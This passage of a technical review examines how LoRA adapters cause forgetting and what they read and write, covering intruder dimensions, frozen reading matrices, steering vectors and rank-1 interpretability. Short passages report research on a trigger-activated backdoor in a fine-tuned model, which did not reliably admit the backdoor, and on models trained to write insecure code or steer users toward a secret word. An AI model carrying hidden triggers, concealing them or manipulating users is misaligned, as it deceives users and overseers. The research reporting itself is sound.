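These figures don't establish that intruders cause forgetting, because a higher learning rate or longer training makes the whole update larger, which could increase both. The count also doesn't measure how strong each intruder is. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes a different fine-tuning method, found that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders with a large combined strength, or the reverse.

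### Weakening the intruders

To test causation, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix that had one and multiplied its singular value σ by a factor λ. If the intruder reads v and writes u, the edited matrix is

W″ = W′ − (1 − λ)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension. The weights were edited after training, with no further training. The table shows changes in accuracy relative to the unedited model's accuracy, and changes in forgetting relative to the forgetting caused by fine-tuning.

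| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths (MetaMath) | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths (MetaMath) | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |
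| RoBERTa-base, MNLI | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |

The rank-256 maths adapter gave the most striking result. At λ = 0.3, its forgetting fell by a third and it lost almost no accuracy, whereas the rank-16 maths adapter lost 15% of its accuracy at the same setting. Mild weakening reduced accuracy only slightly in nearly every case, but strong weakening caused larger losses.

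A control tested whether the model can tolerate weakening any single strong direction. Weakening a neighbouring pretrained singular vector with a similar singular value sharply increased forgetting and reduced accuracy more than weakening the intruder did. Strengthening the intruders by half increased forgetting, the opposite of weakening them, while accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The loss of accuracy from weakening intruders is not negligible close to full removal, although Shuttleworth and colleagues describe it that way. At λ = 0.1, the rank-1 RoBERTa adapters lost 8.6% to 18.7% of their accuracy on the three tasks tested, and the rank-8 adapters lost 3.3% to 5.6%. Even at λ = 0, the rank-1 models did not return to the base model's performance, because some matrices had no intruder and kept their updates. In the others, the remaining singular vectors had shifted slightly to stay at right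 angles to the intruder.

Scaling down an intruder dimension also scales down the pretrained matrix W's own response to v, because the fine-tuned matrix's output σu combines that response with the adapter's. Suppose W maps v to p and the adapter adds 3q, for a total of p + 3q. Setting λ to 0.3 leaves 0.3p + 0.9q, while at λ = 0 the matrix maps v to zero instead of back to p. This could explain why forgetting in the rank-1 MNLI adapter fell by 14.5% at λ = 0.3 but by only 13.3% at λ = 0.1.

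The control with pretrained vectors doesn't rule out that shrinking almost any large part of the update might reduce forgetting, since the update as a whole caused it. A stricter control would be to shrink the entire update evenly and check whether, for the same reduction in forgetting, accuracy drops more than it does when only the intruder dimensions are shrunk.

Abro and Tahir (2026) made a similar comparison in *Spectral Unforgetting* for full fine-tuning, where intruders are rare. They decomposed the change in each matrix and deleted every singular direction below a cutoff, about 2.86 times the median singular value for a square matrix. Across 14 fine-tuned models, this repaired 81% of the damage on general tests and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. Blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which shrinks the whole change evenly, repaired 76% of the damage and also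 kept 97% of the accuracy. Deletion had a clearer advantage on tests outside the training task, where it kept 73% of the improvements and blending kept 56%.

In these models, the many weak directions caused much of the damage, while the strong ones contained most of what the task needed. Strong new directions are therefore not the only source of forgetting, even if they cause much of it in LoRA.

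### Training on one task after another

If intruders cause forgetting, repeatedly adding them should make a model do worse over time. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. They then tested the model on all six tasks, retraining a small classification head for each.

LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task. As the models trained on more tasks, LoRA forgot earlier ones faster than full fine-tuning did at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. This reverses the single-task result, in which LoRA forgot less. Each new task added more intruder dimensions to the LoRA model, while the fully fine-tuned model's singular vectors stayed close to the pretrained ones.

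The accumulation of intruder dimensions is a plausible cause of the forgetting, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The lowest-rank models also had the highest learning rates, so they may have forgotten more because each update was larger.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) found the opposite over four tasks with the language model BERT-base. Average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 points with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. But the LoRA models finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% compared with 64.5%. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, while Shuttleworth and colleagues' recipe gives 0.00015 for a rank-8 adapter. Pandey's adapters probably learned less to begin with, so they had less to forget. Over six tasks, average forgetting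 was still only 5.6 points, but one task lost about 36.

Merging isn't necessarily harmful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained models to memorise 100 question-and-answer sets in sequence. Merging each adapter and starting a new one preserved more than training a single adapter throughout, and was one of the two changes that helped most. The other was mixing in practice examples generated by the previous version of the model. Combined with two further safeguards, these changes raised final accuracy over all the sets from 1.2% to 34.9%.

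That experiment tested memorised answers and compared two ways of using LoRA, so it doesn't contradict the finding that full fine-tuning can retain more than merged adapters. It suggests that reusing one adapter can cause even more forgetting than merging, perhaps because new tasks overwrite the same few pairs.

### Strength above the threshold

Xie and Alanwar tested whether damage depends on where an update crosses the intruder threshold as well as on the update's size. They strengthened an adapter either only in the matrices that their formula placed above the threshold or only in those below it, keeping the total Frobenius norm equal. They measured damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over k tokens has a perplexity of k.

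On the rank-256 Mistral adapter, strengthening the matrices above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while putting the same total norm into the matrices below it raised perplexity to only 39. This gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because nearly all the matrices were in the first group. Mistral-7B has 224 adapted matrices, seven in each of 32 layers, and 221 were above the threshold, so the test compared strengthening almost all of them with concentrating an equal norm in the other three.

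Xie and Alanwar consider the ratio conservative, because matching the norm pushes some matrices in the lower group past their own thresholds. But damage to 221 matrices can compound across layers in a way that damage to three can't. The test on Qwen2.5-7B is more informative because its groups were closer in size, with 143 matrices above the threshold and 53 below. Perplexity rose by 4.20 in one condition and 2.69 in the other, a ratio of 1.56. On Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was about 1.5. Position relative to the threshold seems to matter, but much less than the Mistral figures suggest.

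They also multiplied whole adapters by the factor t from the previous section and recorded the value of t at which perplexity first exceeded 1.5 times the base model's. Across 16 adapters, this value had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the median t at which intruders appeared, and was typically 1.4 times as large. The rank-256 maths adapter for Llama, whose intruders appeared at a median t of 1.74, had a perplexity of 7.2 at t = 1, 13.7 at t = 2 and 15,562 at t = 4.

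The order of events is consistent with intruders helping to cause the forgetting, but t measures an update's strength relative to the adapter as trained. If one adapter's update is twice as large as another's and otherwise identical, intruders and any other damage will appear at half the value of t. Some correlation between intruders and forgetting would therefore arise even if the update's overall size caused the forgetting.

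### Capping the strength

If crossing the threshold causes harm, keeping adapters below it should reduce forgetting. Xie and Alanwar lowered α separately for each matrix so that the update's strongest direction would finish training at no more than 0.7 times the critical strength θ_c. They estimated how strong the updates would become using one constant from an earlier training run. Matrices already below the cap kept their usual α.

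| Rank-256 Mistral adapter | Rise in general perplexity | Perplexity on the task | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.71 | 1.427 | 64.6% |
| Capped strength | 1.77 | 1.333 | 66.0–68.4% |
| Half the learning rate, no cap | 1.12 | 1.318 | 68.8% |

The GSM8K range covers several reduced-strength versions. The cap cut forgetting by 62% with no loss on the task. Ordinary training had lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, from 62.6% to 53.4%, and the reduced-strength versions reached 57.8% to 58.5%. Raising the cap to 1.3 times θ_c made forgetting 30% worse.

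However, the cap doesn't need to target individual matrices to work. Lowering α everywhere by the same average amount did about as well, though perplexity was 16% worse, with no clear difference in accuracy. Halving the learning rate did slightly better than the cap on every measure in the table, and reached 59.0% accuracy on HellaSwag. The ordinary Mistral adapter was evidently too strong, and any of these adjustments corrected it.

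Halving the learning rate also left far fewer matrices with intruders, so these controls don't rule out intruders as the cause. Qwen's rank-256 adapter had intruders in only a small minority of matrices, and the cap barely changed its forgetting, from 0.35 to 0.34. Halving the learning rate lowered it to 0.14, while GSM8K accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%. These amounts of forgetting are small, but they suggest that shrinking an update can reduce forgetting even when few intruders are present.

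The formula is still useful for prediction. It could identify Mistral as the fragile model from its pretrained weights and a typical adapter strength, without searching over learning rates.

### Updating intermediate components

Reducing strength can limit interference, and so can choosing where the update starts. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) initialized A and B from a chosen block of W's singular directions and froze the rest of W. PiSSA uses the strongest block and MiLoRA uses the weakest. Quercia and colleagues tried blocks in between.

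They first trained rank-32 adapters for an image classifier with 768 singular directions per matrix. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the methods reached nearly the same accuracy but forgot different amounts:

| Starting point | New-task accuracy | Loss on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 92.70% | 6.51 points |
| Strongest directions (PiSSA) | 93.04% | 8.23 points |
| From the 256th direction | 93.11% | 2.59 points |
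| Weakest directions (MiLoRA) | 92.95% | 3.39 points |

On average across 11 image datasets, starting from the 256th direction lowered the score on the original task by 2.57 points, compared with 8.79 for ordinary LoRA and 7.05 for full fine-tuning.

To explain the pattern, they wrote each fine-tuned matrix in the basis of W's original singular vectors. Training a block also disturbed directions outside it, because the trained block could rotate. Starting the block at either end of the spectrum disturbed the strongest direction more than starting it in the middle. When they deleted W's components one at a time, the strongest ones mattered most to the original task, so disturbing them should hurt performance on that task.

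The results for Llama-2-7B are less clear. At a high learning rate, rank-128 adapters initialized from directions halfway down the spectrum scored 42.5% on maths, with a forgetting loss of 3.64. PiSSA at its usual, lower rate scored 39.5%, with a loss of 3.26, so the intermediate adapters learned more but also forgot slightly more. At the high rate, some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs became unstable and their average scores collapsed. The main benefit of intermediate directions in this model was that they allowed a higher learning rate.

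These results suggest that an adapter can learn a task well when its reading directions start as ones W already has, including ones W uses only moderately. They don't show that the adapter keeps those directions, since training changes A as well as B.

### Interference and lost knowledge

LoRA leaves W frozen, so subtracting (α/r)BA restores the original model exactly, even after merging, if you still have the adapter. All the knowledge in the pretrained weights is therefore recoverable in principle, but the adapted model may be unable to use some of it.

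*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that later components misread from features that the activations no longer represent clearly. Suppose a layer represents a feature by writing (1, 0), and a later component reads it with the vector (1, 0), getting 1. If an adapter adds (2, 2) to the same activation, the total is (3, 2) and the component gets 3. The feature is still there, and a component with the reading vector (1, −1) would get the correct value of 1. If the adapter instead adds (−1, 0) whenever the feature is present, it cancels the feature, and no later component can recover it from that activation.

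The λ experiment is good evidence that much of LoRA's forgetting is reversible interference. Weakening one direction per matrix removed up to 52% of the forgetting without any training on general text, so the edited weights must still have contained the information needed for that recovery. The experiment doesn't show whether the intruders had added noise to existing readers' inputs or cancelled features those readers use, since weakening an intruder could repair either.

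In the sequential experiment, Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained the classification head before each test, and LoRA still did worse on earlier tasks. An outdated head therefore can't explain the whole decline. This is some evidence of a deeper loss, although there could still have been mismatches between components inside the model.

Masip and colleagues tried a related repair on an image classifier trained on five tasks in sequence. They rebuilt each task's output layer to follow the features as they moved. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, which suggests that most of the features had faded. The case study is small and doesn't test LoRA, so it can't show how often adapters cause this kind of loss.

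### Strength and direction

Weakening an intruder makes the matrix respond less strongly to v, but the matrix still reads v and writes u. Suppose a later component responds only when its input exceeds 2, and the intruder supplies 10. At λ = 0.3 the component still receives 3 and responds, while at λ = 0 it receives nothing. The adapter may therefore need the intruder's direction, but at far less than its full strength.

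The drop in accuracy near full removal fits this explanation. It was largest in the rank-1 adapters, which have no second pair in the same matrix to compensate. But removal also deletes W's own response to v, so some of the drop could come from damage to an existing reader.

These experiments also don't show that an intruder the task needs is a new reader, since W could already have responded strongly to v. Testing whether the task depends on learning v would require replacing v with a random reading direction and retraining B.

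## Substitution tests: frozen readers and constant vectors

Zhu and colleagues ran a version of this test on whole adapters by freezing A at random values, training only B and comparing the results with ordinary LoRA. If random reading directions do just as well, the task doesn't need the ones that training would have found. Other researchers replaced the adapter with a constant vector, which doesn't read the input at all.

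### How far A moves

Zhu and colleagues first measured how much different trained adapters have in common. They compared subspaces instead of individual rows, since different rows can span the same space. If the rows of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the row spaces of two A matrices with d inputs, the similarity is

‖Q₁Q₂ᵀ‖² / r

using the Frobenius norm. This is 1 for identical subspaces and about r/d for two random ones. For B they compared the column spaces in the same way.

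Starting A at zero and B at random values tended to reverse the earlier pattern, in which A depended mostly on its random start and B mostly on the task. The A matrices in ordinary LoRA are therefore similar partly because A is the matrix that starts at random.

*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) found the same dependence in LLaMA2-7B. A matrices for classification and summarisation were highly similar when they shared a seed, but those with different seeds had little in common, even on the same task. *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (2026) examined adapters that separate clients trained on their own data. The row spaces of A ended close to where they began, and the changes training made to A agreed only weakly between clients.

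However, a reading direction can change in an important way without moving far. Suppose a row of A has length 1 and its dot product with some unit vector v is 0.016, which is typical for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. If training adds 0.1v to the row, its cosine similarity with its starting value is still about 0.995, but its dot product with v grows about sevenfold. To test whether such changes matter, researchers have to prevent them and measure the effect on the task.

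### Why random readings can be enough

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference between A and B with a linear regression problem. Suppose the ideal change to W is Δ, and the inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ. They compared the best possible adapter when one of its matrices is frozen at random:

- **Frozen B.** If the columns of B are random orthonormal directions U, the best A is UᵀΔ. The adapter can correct only the part of the error that lies in those r output directions, which is on average a fraction r/d_out of the squared error.
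- **Frozen A.** If the rows of A are random orthonormal directions Q, the best B is ΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹. This is ordinary regression from the r measurements Qx to the desired change in output. B can write in any direction, so the result depends on how well the r measurements predict the relevant parts of the input.

With 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 16, an adapter with B frozen can correct about 0.4% of the squared error. An adapter with A frozen can correct all of it if the inputs occupy at most 16 dimensions, but only about 0.4% if they vary equally in all 4,096. The advantage of freezing A therefore comes from redundancy in the inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that, when the rank is small compared with the dimension, freezing A is with high probability at least as good as freezing B.

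For example, suppose every input is a multiple t of (1, 2, 0), and a trained pair reads a = (1, 0, 0) and writes b = (0, 0, 5). It reads t and adds (0, 0, 5t). A random reading direction q = (0.6, −0.2, 0.7) reads 0.2t from the same input, so pairing q with b = (0, 0, 25) gives exactly the same output on the training data.

On an input outside the training data, such as (0, 0, 1), the trained pair reads 0 and adds nothing, while the random pair reads 0.7 and adds (0, 0, 17.5). A frozen A can therefore do well on the task but interfere more than a trained A on other inputs.

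Random readings should do badly when the task depends on a direction that the rest of the activation doesn't help predict. If activations vary equally in 100 directions and only one of them, v, matters, then 16 random readings capture on average 16% of the variance along v, while a single trained row equal to v captures all of it. A large vector that an experimenter inserts would be easier to detect, because it could dominate even random readings.

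*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) offers another explanation, based on the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the model's output on another. At the start of LoRA training, a step on x changes the adapter's output for x′ in proportion to (Ax)·(Ax′). The theory assumes that the kernel stays constant during training, which is closer to true when A is frozen because the kernel depends on A.

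A random A roughly preserves these dot products. With suitable scaling, two unit inputs at right angles typically have a dot product of about ±0.25 after a rank-16 random projection, instead of zero. An adapter can often work well despite this error, but it could be harmful if the task depends on fine distinctions between inputs.

### Scores with random readings

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on language models and on vision transformers (ViTs), which classify images:

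| Model and test | Train A and B | Train B only | Train A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, average of seven language tasks | 87.2 | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| BART-Large, news summaries (ROUGE-1) | 43.78 (rank 8) | 42.91 (rank 16) | 42.37 (rank 16) |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU exam questions | 44.76 (rank 32) | 46.46 (rank 64) | 44.51 (rank 32) |
| ViT, Office-Home images, familiar style | 78.54 | 77.66 | 72.36 |
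| ViT, VLCS images, unfamiliar sources | 56.43 | 75.81 | 72.50 |
| ViT, TerraIncognita wildlife photos, familiar location | 87.33 | 79.88 | 78.65 |

Ranks are 8 unless marked otherwise, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The RoBERTa result is the clearest evidence that random readings can suffice. Training B alone stayed within 1.3 points of ordinary LoRA or beat it on every task, not just on average.

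Part of the disadvantage of freezing B in these tests comes from its initial scale. When B was initialized with the kind of random values that LoRA software normally gives A, freezing it gave an average score of only 64.4 on the RoBERTa tasks, and training both matrices from that start gave 69.3. A better-scaled random B raised the frozen score to 85.1.

The LLaMA-2 result is less informative because ordinary LoRA improved on the base model by only 1.6 points, so there was little learning to lose by freezing A. The reported average for training B alone at rank 32 (45.36) is also inconsistent with its category scores, since all four are lower than LoRA's but the average is higher.

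On the VLCS images, training either matrix alone did much better than training both. This suggests the advantage there came from training fewer parameters, which reduces overfitting, rather than from random readings in particular.

With A frozen, a rank-16 adapter reached only 80.48% accuracy on TerraIncognita, compared with 87.33% for ordinary rank-8 LoRA, which has about as many trainable parameters, and 95.05% for full fine-tuning. Learning what to read therefore seems to matter on these photographs, but training A alone did no better, so the task needs changes to both matrices.

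### Better choices of frozen readings

A frozen matrix A can be computed from data instead of drawn at random. *IPA* (Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2025) ran the task data through the base model and set the rows of A to the top principal components of the activations, the directions in which they varied most. This step used no task gradients. The paper then trained rank-32 adapters for eight commonsense tests, with A either frozen or trainable.

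| Model | Random A, frozen | Random A, trained | Principal components, frozen | Principal components, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 73.8 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 81.3 | 83.1 | 82.0 | 83.6 |

In three of the four models, an A frozen at principal components did at least as well as a trained A that started at random. The base model's activations already use these directions heavily, so the result favours reuse of existing information over new readers. Some differences may come from tuning, because Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate whether or not A was trainable. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain from replacing a frozen random A came from a single yes-no test.

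Training A mattered more in their image tests, where adapters had rank 8. It raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 74.7% when A started from random values and from 73.7% to 76.5% when A started from principal components.

*TLoRA* (2026) also chooses A from the task data and freezes it, and found little loss from freezing it in its main comparison. The frozen version scored 9.08% on the MATH problem set and the trainable version 8.78%. But in a comparison with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the trainable version went from 0.3 points behind to about one point ahead. This fits the earlier finding that the reading directions move slowly, so short experiments may understate the value of training them.

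### Freezing A at very low ranks

In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) ran the most thorough test of freezing, choosing the learning rate separately for each configuration. In their main task, Llama-3.2-1B had to rewrite the names in a sentence as a fixed one-line JSON structure, which the base model never produced. They scored only the format, not whether the names were right.

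At rank 2, they froze one matrix at the strongest or weakest singular directions of W and trained the other. Accuracy was 77% to 78% with A frozen and 58% to 65% with B frozen, compared with 80% for ordinary LoRA. Freezing A at random values also beat freezing B, by 10 to 18 points. The advantage of freezing A persisted on this task with 16 times as much training, but on a set of science questions it disappeared by the end of a run four times as long.

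Learned reading directions still had some value. When Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth froze A at the directions an ordinary adapter had learned, accuracy on the JSON task was 3.85 points higher than when they froze it at singular directions of W. One of their control checks failed in this experiment, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Frozen readings also did worse outside the training data. On sentences with two names, which the training data didn't include, an adapter whose A was frozen at W's strongest directions got the format right 4.92% of the time, versus 33.82% when B was frozen instead. Freezing A caused more forgetting than freezing B in 4 of 16 tests and less in none. This resembles the (0, 0, 1) example, where a frozen reading direction matched the trained one only on familiar inputs.

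The regression argument doesn't account for all of their results. Across 40 configurations, a prediction based on the analysis by Zhu and colleagues was negatively correlated with the measured advantage of freezing A. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth suggest instead that the useful output directions move more during training than the useful input directions. In one ordinary adapter, the gradient's main input directions at the start and end of training overlapped by 0.415, and its main output directions by 0.108, on a scale where random subspaces score 0. They consider this explanation unproven, partly because it doesn't explain why even random readings do well.

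### Adapters that write along one line

Freezing A prevents an adapter from learning what to read, but the adapter's output still depends on its input. A steering vector removes that dependence by adding the same vector to the activations for every input. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, compared the two in Gemma 3 12B.

They studied cases where a model learns a fact from indirect evidence and applies it in new situations. In one task, they trained the model on distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities, then tested whether it could name the hidden city and answer questions about it. In another, they trained the model to predict the outputs of a function with a meaningless name, then asked it to describe the function. In a third, they trained it to choose risky or safe options, then asked about its attitude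 to risk.

Wang and colleagues put a rank-64 adapter on the down matrix of a single MLP block. This often worked as well as adapters on every layer, and it worked much better on the city and function tasks. They recorded the adapter's output for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosine similarity between any two outputs was almost always close to 1, so the outputs lay nearly on one line even though the adapter had 64 pairs.

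The adapter's own output could still be c(x)b, where b is a fixed direction and the coefficient c(x) varies between tokens. LoRA has no bias term, so it can add a nearly constant vector only by reading something nearly constant in its input. For instance, if every activation has a component of about 2 along some direction, a pair that reads that direction adds about 2b at every token.

To test whether the coefficient matters, Wang and colleagues extracted a single vector from the adapter's outputs and added it with a fixed strength. On the function task, the fixed vector matched the adapter in some early layers, but it was less consistent and generalised worse overall. Vectors they trained directly performed as well as LoRA or better on the risk, function and city tasks.

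### The codename tokens

For the function and city tasks, however, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the codename's tokens. The vector may have supplied the meaning "Tokyo", but the experimenters did the reading step themselves by choosing where that meaning applied.

An adapter has to determine where to add the Tokyo vector itself. If it added the vector at every token, the model might treat Paris as Tokyo too. It could avoid this by responding mainly to "City 12345", perhaps by using neurons that already detect the codename or by learning a new combination of neurons that does. The trained vector's success is therefore good evidence that the model can use such a vector once it is in the right place, but it doesn't show how the adapter detects the codename.

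The risk task is a better test of a constant vector because the researchers added the vector at the last token before the answer, whatever the prompt contained. The vector they extracted from the safe-choice adapter was closest to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", which suggests that the vector pushed the model towards a concept the model already had.

A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. In a backdoor task, the model had to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. A vector at the last token achieved nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, though neither it nor LoRA made the model reliably report the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's attention queries with those from the unsteered model, the trigger stopped working. The vector had probably changed the queries so that the frozen model's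 existing attention heads picked up information from the trigger.

### Behavioural self-awareness

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to models that describe behaviour they learned in fine-tuning. They trained one model to take financial risks, another to write insecure code, and others to steer the user into saying a secret word ("ring" or "spring"). They measured the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

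| Intervention | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The trained vector matched or beat the rank-1 adapter in every case, so the adapter's reading direction isn't needed to reach these scores. The larger adapter still did better on the word tasks, but it also had many more writing directions and acted on more layers.

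The vectors were specific to each behaviour. Those for risk and insecure code had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and applying one behaviour's vector to the other gave scores of only 0.10 to 0.22. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models learn separate forms of self-awareness rather than a general one.

The vector could raise some of the scores just by making certain words more likely. One test question is whether the model prefers risk or safety, and another is whether it writes secure or insecure code. Making "risk" or "insecure" more likely would produce the expected answer without the model examining its own behaviour. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a vector can activate an existing concept than that it creates self-knowledge.

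### Constant vectors for reasoning

Solving mathematics problems is a more demanding test, because the model has to respond differently at every step. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one constant vector per layer with reinforcement learning, leaving the weights frozen. They compared this with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning. These are the results of training and testing on GSM8K:

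| Model | Base | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63% | 73.84% | 76.49% | 78.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26% | 79.89% | 85.41% | 86.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08% | 70.36% | 74.24% | 76.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03% | 87.22% | 85.41% | 87.22% |

The vectors achieved 88% to 100% of the gain from full fine-tuning. In the three models where they fell short, LoRA closed between 52% and 84% of the remaining gap. Sinii and colleagues think LoRA helps because it can adjust what it adds to each activation. That is plausible, but rank-4 LoRA also has more parameters than the vectors and can write in more directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading.

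The gains overstate how much mathematics the models learned. The reward required the correct answer in a particular box format, and the base models probably scored near 1% more because they didn't use that format than because they couldn't solve school problems.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about 75% of the vector's gain. Starting the answer this way seems to lead the model into a style of solution it could already produce.

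The vector for the layer before that acted mainly through the last MLP block. It kept more than half of its gain when the researchers inserted it after the attention step, bypassing attention. Vectors also transferred between related models. Those trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain from that model's own vectors, but transfer in the opposite direction achieved only 38%. This transfer is some evidence that the two models share components that respond to the vectors.

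### What a constant vector can change

A constant vector doesn't depend on the input, so any input-dependent behaviour it produces must come from components the model already has. Success with a constant vector is therefore stronger evidence for rerouting than success with a frozen random A, which still measures the input along r directions. However, the existing components may have been inactive before. If a neuron reads direction v but its total input is too low for it to respond, a constant vector can raise that total and switch on this dormant reader without changing the weights that read v.

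A successful vector also doesn't show that the original adapter worked the same way. Wang and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same function from different random seeds were often dissimilar. An adapter could therefore solve a task differently from the vector, possibly by using a new reader. The substitution shows only that the task doesn't require a new reader.

That conclusion also depends on the choice of tasks. Gemma had already learned about Tokyo, caution and simple functions, and the reasoning models had been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so there was little need for an adapter to learn a new reader. Random sequences like those Tan and colleagues used would be a harder test, because the base model has no representation of their content to activate.

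### Where the input has to matter

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for where constant vectors stop working. They trained the vectors to imitate models already improved by reinforcement learning. One vector per layer recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks, which included mathematics, science and code.

The vectors did much worse when the model they had to imitate had not been trained with reinforcement learning. As the difference between the two models grew, full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then constant vectors. Cai and colleagues infer that larger differences require corrections that depend more on the input. But the three methods also rank in this order by number of trainable parameters, which could explain the result instead.

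Another experiment distinguishes between the two explanations. When Cai and colleagues changed only one layer, a constant vector worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, while LoRA worked at every depth they tried. They replaced the constant vector with bσ(a·h), where h is the activation, a is a single reading direction, b is a single writing direction and σ is a nonlinear gate with values between 0 and 1. This improved performance at all four late layers they tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant in place of σ(a·h) did not reproduce the improvement.

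The comparison holds the number of writing directions at one, so the gain must come from responding to the input. In late layers, the gate was usually close to 0 or 1, so it mostly switched the vector on for some tokens and off for others. In earlier layers, its values were spread more evenly. Cai and colleagues suggest that a constant vector added early can come to depend on context as later layers process it, while few layers remain to process one added near the output.

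This is direct evidence that an adapter sometimes needs to read, even when it writes in only one direction. It doesn't show whether the reading direction a has to be new, since the gate might distinguish tokens by something the model's own components already read.

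## Inspection: what trained adapters respond to

In a rank-1 adapter, the reading a·x is a single number for each adapted matrix and each token. Researchers can record it while the model processes text and see which tokens give the largest values. If all the high readings are on chemical names, the adapter seems to respond to chemistry.

Single readings are less meaningful at higher ranks, because an invertible matrix M can remix the rows of A without changing the adapter. At rank 1, M is a nonzero number, so the reading can change only in scale and sign, as Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*.

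### The readings of a reasoning adapter

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They adapted all seven matrices in each of Qwen's 64 layers, which gives 448 readings per token, 192 from MLP matrices and 256 from attention matrices.

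| Test | Base model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The 73% figure is rough because AIME has only 30 problems and the adapter solved three fewer than full fine-tuning. Still, the adapter learned most of what full fine-tuning did, so what it responds to is worth examining.

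For each reading, Ward, Riechers and Shai collected the 64 training passages where its value was highest. They had a language model describe what the passages had in common and grade how well the description fitted. It graded 22% of the readings as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for neurons in the base model's MLPs. The adapter's readings responded more often than the neurons did to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. One responded to the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and another to numbers marking positions in the names of molecules.

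They also trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on all 448 readings together. Of its roughly 2,000 working features, the language model graded 62% as clear and another 22% as broad but consistent. The clear ones included a feature for "is" when it means equality and one for "closed" in topology.

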